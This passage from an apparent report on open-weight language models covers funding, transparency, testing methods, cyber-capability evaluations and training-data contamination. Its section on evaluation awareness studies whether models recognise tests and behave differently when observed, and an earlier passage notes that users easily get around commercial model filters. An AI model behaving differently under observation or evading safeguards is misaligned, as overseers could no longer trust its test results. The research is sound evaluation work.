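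Public and charitable funders don't need a model to earn back its cost. EleutherAI shared a grant of time on the US government's Summit supercomputer with two other research groups, and Biderman asked for more such support in her Senate statement. Governments can also have their own aims. When MBZUAI (2026) and its partners released K2 Think V2 in January, they called it a milestone for the technological sovereignty of the United Arab Emirates. Openness can also help a late entrant compete when it can't offer the best model. MBZUAI's *K2-V2* (2025) promoted its model as the only fully open alternative to Chinese open-weight models, whose developers reveal little about how they built them.

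None of these groups had a lead to lose, either. GPT-3 already existed when EleutherAI set out to copy it. Liu, Tan and colleagues argued that K2-65B added no new risk because better models, such as Llama 3, could already be downloaded. K2 Horizon is closer to the frontier but still behind it. In IFM's own comparison of its largest K2 Horizon model with three closed models on 17 tests, the best closed model scores higher on all but one, which measures how often a model avoids making up an answer. Those three weren't the strongest closed models, since OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra the day K2 Horizon came out.

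### Closed labs' reasons

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the computing power, and how OpenAI had built the dataset and trained the model. The report cited competition and the safety implications of large models as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change.

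In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. This safety argument is a reason to withhold training methods as well as weights.

Concerns about misuse and theft apply mainly to the weights. Someone who has them can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot take the copies back. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its protection against theft of the weights because it could not rule out the model helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Publishing the weights would make that protection useless.

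Biderman replies that closed models aren't safe either and that their dangers are hidden. She points out that users can easily get around the filters on commercial models and that companies have suspended the accounts of researchers who tested them. Both are good reasons to let outsiders test closed models, but they don't address the worry about release. A closed developer can repair a filter or block a user, which a developer of open weights can't do.

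Lambert went further in 2024 and wrote that many of the risks experts had predicted from open models had been disproved. A reader objected that the paper he cited showed only that there was too little evidence to prove those risks. The reader was right that a lack of evidence doesn't disprove a risk, and today's models are far more capable than the ones they were discussing.

EleutherAI accepts part of the closed labs' case for withholding research. Phang and colleagues say that the organization considers possible harms before major releases and that some research shouldn't be public.

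Privacy is a reason to withhold some data. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 lists training data that includes non-public data from third parties and conversations from users who had agreed to this use, which is very different from agreeing to publication. Open developers have a milder version of the problem because web pages also contain personal details, which LLM360 tries to remove before training.

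These reasons don't explain everything closed labs withhold. The risk of misuse hardly explains why they would withhold a training run's energy use or the annotators' pay. In 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its GPT-OSS models but not the training data. If OpenAI considered those weights safe enough to publish, competition and copyright are more likely reasons than misuse for keeping the data private.

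### Copyright as a deterrent

The Pile shows how publishing data can create legal trouble. Its Books3 section held the text of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA model, from February 2023, named Books3 as a source. That July a group of authors sued Meta and cited the passage in their complaint. In August the site hosting Books3 took it down after a Danish anti-piracy group complained to the site. If Meta had described its data only as "publicly available text", the plaintiffs would have had much less evidence to start from.

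Biderman told the Senate forum that "openness is a liability" and that every incentive pushed developers to disclose less. She said she spoke each month with another organisation that wanted to be more open but held back because the law was unclear. She didn't name these organisations, and she runs an institute that would benefit from clearer rules. Still, the incentive she describes is visible in LLM360's documentation. The page for K2-65B names the book collection it used and puts it at 6.2% of the training text, details a publisher's lawyer would want to know. The ODC-By licence offers no protection because it doesn't cover the texts themselves.

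Secrecy also offers only partial protection. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It had never published that collection, and the extent of the downloading came out in court. A closed developer can avoid giving evidence to people who haven't sued, but it may have to produce that evidence once a case reaches discovery.

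Open developers have tried ways to publish with less legal risk. The Common Pile uses only text that is openly licensed or out of copyright, which rules out most modern books and much of the web. According to KIberblick, IFM promised to release either K2 Horizon's training data or the recipe for making it, so it could withhold texts it had no right to distribute. IFM also pretrained the model on about ten trillion tokens of machine-written text, which might be easier to share. But K2 Team describe synthetic data as most effective when it is derived from existing documents, so it may still raise copyright questions.

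### Does openness make developers transparent?

In 2023, Liu, Qiao and colleagues roughly tested whether companies that release a model's weights also disclose a lot about how they trained it. For 14 earlier models with downloadable weights, they recorded which of seven other things the developer had made public: the training code, the settings, checkpoints of the weights, the extra files needed to resume training from a checkpoint, the mix of data sources, the order of the data and the data itself.

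| Items public, out of 7 | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia (EleutherAI), BLOOM (BigScience) |
| 5 | OpenLLaMA (academic researchers), INCITE (Together) |
| 4 | OPT (Meta) |
| 3 | MPT (MosaicML) |
| 2 | LLaMA (Meta), Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) |
| 1 | Llama 2 (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) |
| 0 | Mistral (Mistral AI), Yi (01.AI) |

The weights are available for every model, but the number of other items published ranges from zero to seven. Meta's three models are the most informative comparison because they come from the same company. Meta published four items with the first model in May 2022, two with the second, and one with Llama 2 in July 2023, while still letting people download the weights. Llama 2 came out less than two weeks after authors sued Meta, too soon for the lawsuit to be an obvious explanation, though Meta may have anticipated the legal risk.

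The developers' aims explain the table better. The four models with full marks came from EleutherAI and BigScience, a large research collaboration, and both existed to give researchers something to study. Together and MosaicML, whose models scored in the middle, sold computing or training services, so they had a business reason to show customers how training works.

Meta's reasons for releasing weights didn't apply to releasing data. Lambert thinks Meta wanted to weaken competitors by giving away what they sell, and free weights are enough for that. A reader who had worked at both Google and Meta offered a kinder explanation, that Meta needed a good model for its own products anyway, so releasing it cost nothing, whereas OpenAI's business was selling access to its models.

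Public money doesn't guarantee disclosure. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, is state-backed like MBZUAI, but its Falcon model met only two of the seven criteria. The institute did release part of its web data, which LLM360 used to train Amber. By contrast, the company Nomic published its data while it was competing with OpenAI to sell a general-purpose model, but its public commitment to doing so weakened when it found different customers.

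Openness and transparency mostly seem to depend on a developer's purpose and who funds it. Openness itself probably also encourages transparency. A promise to publish everything is easy to check, as IFM found a day after its launch, and people who can download a model will notice if the documentation is wrong. But a company can keep releasing weights while disclosing less each time, as Meta did with OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2.

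### Whether the practice could survive at the frontier

K2 Horizon shows that a developer can publish nearly everything about a fairly large model. Its biggest model has more than five times as many weights as K2-V2, and four of its six models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Few organisations can pay for training on that scale without selling the result. Lambert wrote in 2024 that Ai2 could easily use ten times the computing power it had, and EleutherAI stopped competing on model size years ago.

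Storage also becomes a problem as models grow. Liu, Tan and colleagues saved 360 checkpoints in the first stage of training K2-65B but had uploaded only 120 of them, because each took up more than 100 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of the 375-billion-weight model would need about 750 gigabytes, and 360 of them would need 270 terabytes.

A government willing to pay could solve the problems of money and storage, but a developer's lead over its competitors is a harder obstacle. A company at the frontier that published its training methods would be giving competitors what keeps it ahead, and its investors would object. It also couldn't argue, as Liu, Tan and colleagues could for K2-65B, that its model added no new risk because better ones were already public. A government might also be less willing to share a model that gave it a military or economic advantage.

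Full openness therefore looks sustainable for developers somewhat behind the frontier that have public or charitable funding or another product to sell. A leading company could still publish the data mix and training code of a model it has retired. This would help competitors much less than publishing those of its current model, although the copyright risk would remain. The company could also disclose its energy use and how it treats its annotators now, since neither would help competitors much or make the model easier to misuse.

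## Testing a model whose weights are public

Many developers publish a model's weights and little else, so the weights are what outside testers most often have to work with.

### What weights add to an API

Outsiders can start testing a model as soon as its weights are online. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month it came out, and didn't need Moonshot's agreement. Testing a closed model requires an account, which the developer can suspend.

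Downloaded weights also stay the same. A closed developer can change or retire a model, and outsiders then can't repeat earlier tests on it. Renting an open model from a hosting company carries the same risk. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, sent identical requests to eight open models through a commercial service to see how much the answers varied. Within ten weeks the service had withdrawn four of them, so nobody can rerun the study as Sarkar designed it. Someone with saved copies of the weights could still run those models, though perhaps not with the same software.

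The software used to run a model can change its test results. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, ran three small models on six benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with scoring rules), using five software packages for each. In one part of the study, with random sampling turned off, a model should have given the same answers whichever package ran it. Llama 3.2 1B's scores still differed from its scores with the baseline package by an average of 0.055 with one package and 0.049 with another, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gemma 3 1B, the average difference never exceeded 0.010. The package with the 0.055 difference uses a converted copy of the weights, so the software may not explain all of that difference. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the effect could be larger or smaller in bigger models.

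A tester who has the weights can keep the software version, numerical precision and sampling settings constant, and report them all. An API user can set some of these but seldom knows what software the developer runs or when it changes.

Examining or retraining the weights can also reveal abilities that prompting misses. Some closed developers offer fine-tuning and a little internal information through an API, but much less than researchers get from the weights.

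### How researchers use open weights

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has counted what researchers do with open weights. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) searched for papers that named one of eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, for a total of 557 reviews of 516 papers, since some papers named several models. In 258 of the reviews, the research used a model in a way that required its weights.

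For comparison, the CSET team reviewed about 200 papers that named closed models and found 137 that had used one. Of these, 129 prompted GPT-4 or Claude 3 without fine-tuning it. The other eight fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and the team found them only by looking specifically for that use.

Miller and colleagues sorted everything they found into eight kinds of use. Five require weights, two mostly do, and only prompting doesn't:

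| Use | Requires weights? | Share of the 258 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Mostly | 67% |
| Examining a model's internals | Mostly | 27% |
| Compressing a model so that it needs less hardware | Yes | 27% |
| Other modifications | Yes | 16% |
| Continuing pretraining on large amounts of new text | Yes | 8% |
| Combining models or parts of models | Yes | 8% |
| Measuring how models run on different hardware | Yes | 1% |
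| Prompting | No | Not counted |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways. The figure of 258 out of 557 doesn't mean that under half of research on open models needs weights, because many of the other papers only mentioned a model, and the team deliberately left out papers that only prompted one.

Fine-tuning and examination count as "mostly" because closed developers offer limited versions of both. As of June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning API accepted up to 512 megabytes of data unless a user asked for more. It offered three training methods and a few settings, and reported only error and accuracy figures from the training run. That is enough for some research. One group used 3,600 invented statements to show that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that "B is A", and found the same weakness in the closed GPT-3 and the open Llama 1. But OpenAI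 halved the data limit from one gigabyte while the CSET team was working, so a researcher planning a two-year project can't rely on the terms staying the same.

Prompting is also harder when the developer controls the model. Researchers who tested GPT-4's mathematics through its website, before they had API access, could not tell which version they were using or adjust the randomness of its answers. Still, looking inside a model doesn't always help much. Miller and colleagues describe a study of how well models express their own confidence, in which methods using only prompts did not do much worse than methods using internal information.

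The CSET study has several limits. It covers papers from 2019 to 2024, and choosing them by citations favours older work and popular topics. Most of the open models had 7 to 70 billion weights, and the closed models used for comparison came almost entirely from two families. After the team classified one popular fine-tuning method as needing weights, OpenAI added it to its API. The study is good evidence that weights allow more kinds of research, but it doesn't measure how much they improve safety testing, because many of the papers aimed to make models cheaper or better at a task.

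### What prompting alone can establish

A tester can use prompts to estimate an upper limit on a model's failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 prompts is (1 − *p*)^300. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

If a model completes a large number of trials, *n*, without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. With 300 such trials, the bound is about 1%, and a model that fails 1% of the time would fail 10,000 times a day on a service that answers a million requests a day.

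The bound holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so a sample of ordinary customer questions gives no bound on failures when someone is deliberately trying to cause them. Sending 100 prompts three times each doesn't give 300 independent trials, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The bound also depends on the tester recognising failures when they occur.

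The arithmetic is the same for open and closed models, but a tester who has downloaded the weights can run all 30,000 trials on one version and then investigate any failure on that same version.

### Shared code for repeating a test

To repeat a test, testers need to use the same model and put the questions to it in the same way. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is free software that packages each benchmark with instructions for running it. These instructions specify where the questions come from, how to turn each one into a prompt, what to measure and how to calculate the score. The current documentation lists more than 60 benchmarks, which testers can run on downloaded models or through compatible APIs.

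*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model can express a correct answer in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Many benchmarks avoid this comparison by using multiple choice. The harness gives the model a question and calculates how much probability the model assigns to each available answer by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Longer answers tend to get lower totals because they have more tokens. Some testers correct for length and others don't, which can change the chosen answer.

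The format of the prompt can matter even more. In the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software compares the probabilities of the full answers. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters. Biderman and colleagues tried both on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%:

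| Model | Cloze | Lettered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads Llama-2-7B by under seven points in one prompt format and by almost 30 in the other. On an easier set of questions, GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% with cloze prompts and 26.5% with lettered ones. Biderman and colleagues found from its outputs that it was failing to follow the lettered format. They point out that if that format had been standard when EleutherAI built the model, the group might have blamed its training data and wasted much work and computing time looking for a fault.

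Scoring rules cause similar problems. MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions. A model's average over all the questions can differ by several points from the average of its subject scores. When other researchers tested the same models with three programs for running MMLU, including the harness, the rankings differed.

With the harness, a tester can publish one configuration file and the software's version number, and others can run the same test. The harness can also save every answer, so critics can check the scoring without paying to run the model again. EleutherAI (2026) archived a release in May, which gives papers a fixed copy of the code to cite. The harness works less well with closed models because many APIs don't return the probabilities that the multiple-choice method needs. Testers then have to let the model write an answer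 and use extra software to find the chosen option, which adds another source of variation.

Sharing a test's code doesn't make the test good. Biderman and colleagues report that some people fine-tuned their models to match the format of a public leaderboard that used the harness. A model may also have seen the questions in training (contamination). And the same code can give different scores from run to run if the model or the grader uses random sampling. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines a test in which another language model grades how well AI agents use software tools. It reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 full runs of one unchanged 95-task setup. Anyone comparing two models on a single run each could easily misjudge which is better.

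### Tests of open models' cyberattack skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used open weights to track how quickly dangerous abilities reach models that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. It rated 18 as suitable for technical people without a security background and eight as requiring an expert, with the other 44 in between. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

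In a longer test, the models attacked a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model that was seven months older. AISI concluded that the leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

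That gap is measured in months, so it can shrink even while the difference in skill between the best open and closed models grows. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and was still comparable to models from before those jumps.

AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did little to get their best performance. The simulated network had no defenders. A model that stalled there might have lacked either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI also considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

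AISI and CAISI tested a stronger model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026, a few days before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the institutes ran a reduced set of tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall skill is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks and is less certain than their estimates for other models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

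Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. This shows that it can, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports broadly consistent results. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks, but Irregular could not verify a single success on its hardest set of tasks.

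All these results came from prompting, which doesn't strictly require weights. Having the weights lets other groups rerun the tests on the same open models for as long as they keep a copy. For the comparison with closed American models, UK AISI and CAISI used versions of those models with the usual safeguards switched off, which most outsiders can't get.

### Whether open models recognise a test

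Every test so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often referred to being tested.

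One way to measure a model's evaluation awareness is to show it a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, with 500 conversations and 37 open models of up to 32 billion weights. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test conversation gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Twenty-four of the models beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

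Weights allow a more direct measurement. Researchers record a model's internal numbers while it processes test prompts and ordinary ones, then build a detector, called a probe, from a pattern that separates the two. Heidari and colleagues found that probes separated the prompts in all six models they studied, which had 7 to 49 billion weights, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But when they collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model recognised a test. The probe's score for a prompt also poorly predicted whether the answer would mention testing. A tester who only read the answers would therefore miss most of what the probes detected.

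It's less clear what the probes detect. Benchmark questions often look different from everyday requests, with lettered options and standard layouts. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, and a typical probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. After Devbunova trained a probe on examples that mixed the formats, the error fell to 7.2%, so the model may hold some information about a prompt's purpose as well as its layout. The study used one model with eight billion weights. Its informal "test" prompts all came from a single collection of dialogues, so the improved probe could have learned to recognise that collection rather than the purpose of the prompts.

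Nayan and colleagues had the same problem. When they separated format from purpose, their best model's AUROC fell to 0.622, and several that had done well dropped to around chance or below. Their probes held up much better when they reworded prompts from another dataset, even where the models' own answers became less accurate. But rewording leaves some differences between the two sets of prompts, such as their subject matter.

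Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are better at this. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights and reported that the signal grows steadily with size. Their main analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. They also used the best layer from each model, which favours larger models because they usually have more layers to choose from. Nayan and colleagues, who asked the models directly, found only a weak effect of size and a stronger one from training a model to follow instructions.

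Safety testers need to know whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Nayan and colleagues sent 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, as one would expect if models behave better under observation. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. The models were clearly sensitive to context, but these results don't show that they behave well only when tested.

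The results also depended on the grader. When a language model graded the answers, 21 of 140 comparisons showed a significant effect, compared with one when a simple keyword search was used. Since the model weights are public, other researchers can rerun the prompts and grade the answers themselves.

### Stronger closed models and very large open ones

The strongest models are closed, so findings from open ones may not apply to them. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether their trend continues in the leading closed models. This limitation matters most for numerical results. Heidari and colleagues found some sign of awareness in 6.1% of Olmo 3 32B's answers, but that figure can't be used to estimate the rate in Claude or GPT-6. Findings about testing methods are less affected. If prompts in benchmark format can cause errors in a probe on an open model, a developer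 using the same kind of probe on a closed model should check for the same errors.

Open models can also show roughly what closed models could do some months earlier, at least where someone has compared them directly, as AISI has for cyber skills. Two models with similar scores may still work differently inside, and the cyber results don't show how the models compare on honesty or bias.

Hardware costs limit what testers can do with the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). At two bytes per weight, it would take up 5.6 terabytes and fill the memory of 70 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Devbunova needed one such processor for a model with eight billion weights. Compressing Kimi K3's weights to half a byte each would reduce the number of processors to about 18, but the compressed model might behave differently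 from the original.

Limited computing power affects which models researchers study. Heidari and colleagues left two of their six models, including the largest, out of some experiments for this reason, and Nayan and colleagues ran models with 27 billion weights or more only when they had the resources. Researchers who look inside models therefore tend to use small ones, even when the weights of much stronger models are public.

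Prompting a large open model is far cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A small research group can pay a hosting company for many such runs. But the group then can't inspect the model's internals and depends on the company to keep the same version available, so it loses much of what makes open weights useful for testing.

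## Searching training data for test questions and copied text

A model can do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions. Outsiders can seldom tell from published weights whether this happened, but anyone with the training data can search it for the questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, describe how this contamination happens. Benchmark authors post their questions online, where web crawlers collect them. Many also build questions from material already public, such as Wikipedia articles. When testers send questions to a closed model's API, the developer may store them and train a later model on them.

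### Finding exact matches

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools index the text first. One kind of index, the suffix array, sorts all the strings that start at any word and run to the end of the text. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the sorted strings are "cat saw the dog", "dog", "saw the dog", "the cat saw the dog" and "the dog". The two strings that begin with "the" are next to each other. To find a phrase, the software checks whether it belongs before or after the middle of the sorted list, then repeats this with the remaining half. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps.

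Ai2 uses an index of this kind, infini-gram, in OLMoTrace, a public tool that compares an answer from one of its OLMo models with that model's full training data. For OLMo 2 32B, that data is 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from all stages of training. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool searches all of it within seconds.

OLMoTrace looks for the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. Looking up each of the roughly 100,000 possible passages in a 450-token answer would be slow, so the software looks up only the text from each token to the end of the answer. That full string almost never occurs in the data, but the search ends where it would have been in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible opening with the string, so a single lookup finds the longest match starting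 at that token. The software runs these lookups in parallel and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

Many of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases. To filter them out, the software multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long or contain rare words. The software then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well their wording fits the user's question and the answer.

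Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. Finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. The computer needed 40 terabytes of fast disk storage but no graphics processors. GPT-4o graded the results and rated the top document relevant 63% of the time.

To look for contamination, a tester usually splits each benchmark question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 tokens, called n-grams, and searches the training data for each run. The tester has to choose how long the runs are, whether to allow small differences, and how many runs must match before a question counts as found. Short runs produce false alarms, and long ones miss slightly edited questions.

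Even a long match between a benchmark and the training data can be harmless. Zhang and colleagues searched EleutherAI's Pile for text from a range of benchmarks and found leaked questions, including a sum from the MATH benchmark. They also found stock phrases, such as a definition of prime numbers from a coding exercise, and the full name of a camera lens. Some benchmarks quote news articles, and a model trained on one of those articles hasn't necessarily seen the question about it or the answer.

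Exact matching also works poorly on code, because people who copy code often change the names in it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes preliminary tests of OLMoTrace on code with changed names. OLMoTrace did better than another tool on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than that tool on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked, because every new name broke up the match.

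### Finding paraphrases

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded test questions. They used an embedding model, like Nomic's, to compare passages by meaning. They ran it on 1% of the base model's training data and all the data used later to train the Instruct version, about 260 gigabytes of text in all. This took about two days on eight high-end processors.

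For each problem in two programming benchmarks, they took the 100 closest passages and had a language model judge whether any was essentially the same problem. They checked 190 of these judgements by hand, found them mostly sound, and had a stronger model recheck the positives. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one match, as did 75.9% of those from the competition site CodeForces. Checking only the closest passage would have given 28.4% for CodeForces. The result depends heavily on how extensive the search is, and searching the other 99% of the base data would probably raise the CodeForces figure.

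Many of these matches aren't copies of the test. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data includes a different function that does the same job. Programmers often write such functions, and a student who had seen one in a textbook wouldn't be cheating. Zhang and colleagues prefer the term "train-test overlap" to "contamination" partly because overlap isn't always bad.

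The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of 70% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Ai2 had reported results. Ai2 had tried to remove test questions from its data and had built a tool for finding them.

To measure how much such material helps, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or paraphrases of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whichever version they used. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the half used in training but only two on the other half, while paraphrases added nine points on the first half and seven on the second. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed the same. Fine-tuning on some of a benchmark's questions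 can therefore raise a model's score on the rest without much improving the broader skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Correcting a score for contamination

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 330 of 500 questions correctly and a search finds 100 of the questions in its training data:

| Questions | Number | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the training data | 100 | 90 | 90% |
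| Not found | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| All | 500 | 330 | 66% |

Leaving out the matched questions lowers the score from 66% to 60%. Contamination may not explain all six points, because the matched questions may be easier. Easy questions probably appear on more websites, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a match. If a similar model that had seen none of the questions got 80 of the 100 matched questions and 240 of the 400 unmatched ones right, it would score 64% overall. Contamination would then explain only two of the six points, and the 60% score would understate how well the original model would have done without contamination.

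The clean score can also be too high. The search may have missed paraphrased copies of some of the 400 questions, or training on the other 100 may have helped the model answer these, as it did on MuSR. Chance adds more uncertainty, with a 95% margin of error of about five points either way for a score of 60% on 400 questions.

A tester can check whether the two groups of questions differ in difficulty by comparing how people, or models older than the benchmark, scored on each. This won't give an exact correction, but it will show whether most of the 30-point gap between the groups existed before contamination.

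### The K2 Think case

In September 2025, MBZUAI and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They said it outperformed leading models 20 times its size (MBZUAI, 2025). Cheng, Fan and colleagues list MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models as their affiliation in *K2-Think*, and there is no sign that Petuum took part.

MBZUAI trained K2 Think on public datasets, so researchers at ETH Zurich could compare the training data with the tests. That same month, they reported that the training data included at least 87 of the 173 hard mathematics problems in one test and about 22% of the problems in a coding test.

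The ETH team also objected to the comparisons with other models. K2 Think's scores came from a system that made three attempts at each problem and chose the best. A second model helped to choose and wrote a plan for K2 Think to follow. The other models had one attempt at each problem and no such help. The team needed the datasets to find the test questions, but they found this difference in the published description of the method, which a developer could have provided without releasing any data.

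The overlap made the mathematics and coding scores unreliable, but it didn't show how many points K2 Think had gained, because the model might have solved many of the 87 problems anyway.

MBZUAI doesn't seem to have answered the critique directly, but it addressed the problem in its next version, in January 2026. *K2 Think V2* (2026) lists the removal of test questions among the improvements to the training data and calls the new data "fully decontaminated" from its evaluations. MBZUAI published the filtered dataset, so outsiders can check this claim too.

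The ETH researchers could search only part of the first K2 Think's training data, because MBZUAI had built the model on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which hasn't published the pretraining data.

### Inferring contamination from a model's behaviour

Qwen2.5 was already under suspicion because several research groups had found that reinforcement learning improved its mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or wrong. Llama models trained in the same way gained little or got worse. Either Qwen2.5 was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped, or its training data had included the test questions and reinforcement learning made it better at recalling the answers.

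Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested the second explanation by giving models the first 60% of each question and letting them continue. If a model had never seen a question, it should rarely have been able to produce the rest word for word. These are the shares of questions that each model completed exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
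|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose questions were newer than Qwen2.5, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%. The two rows for AIME, an American school competition, are especially useful because they compare the same kind of question from before and after the model's release. Each has only 30 questions, but a model that was just good at guessing how competition questions end should have got a few right in 2025 as well.

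Wu and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement-learning experiment on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards did not reliably improve it, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. This fits the explanation that random rewards had helped the model recall answers on MATH-500. But it is weaker evidence than the completed questions, because long calculations differ from competition problems in more ways than being new.

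The Qwen2.5 result is convincing, but a search of the training data would reveal more. The result can't show which documents contained the test questions, which stage of training included them, or whether Alibaba had tried to remove them. A model could also have learned from test questions without being able to reproduce them, so failing to complete any doesn't rule out that they were in its training data.

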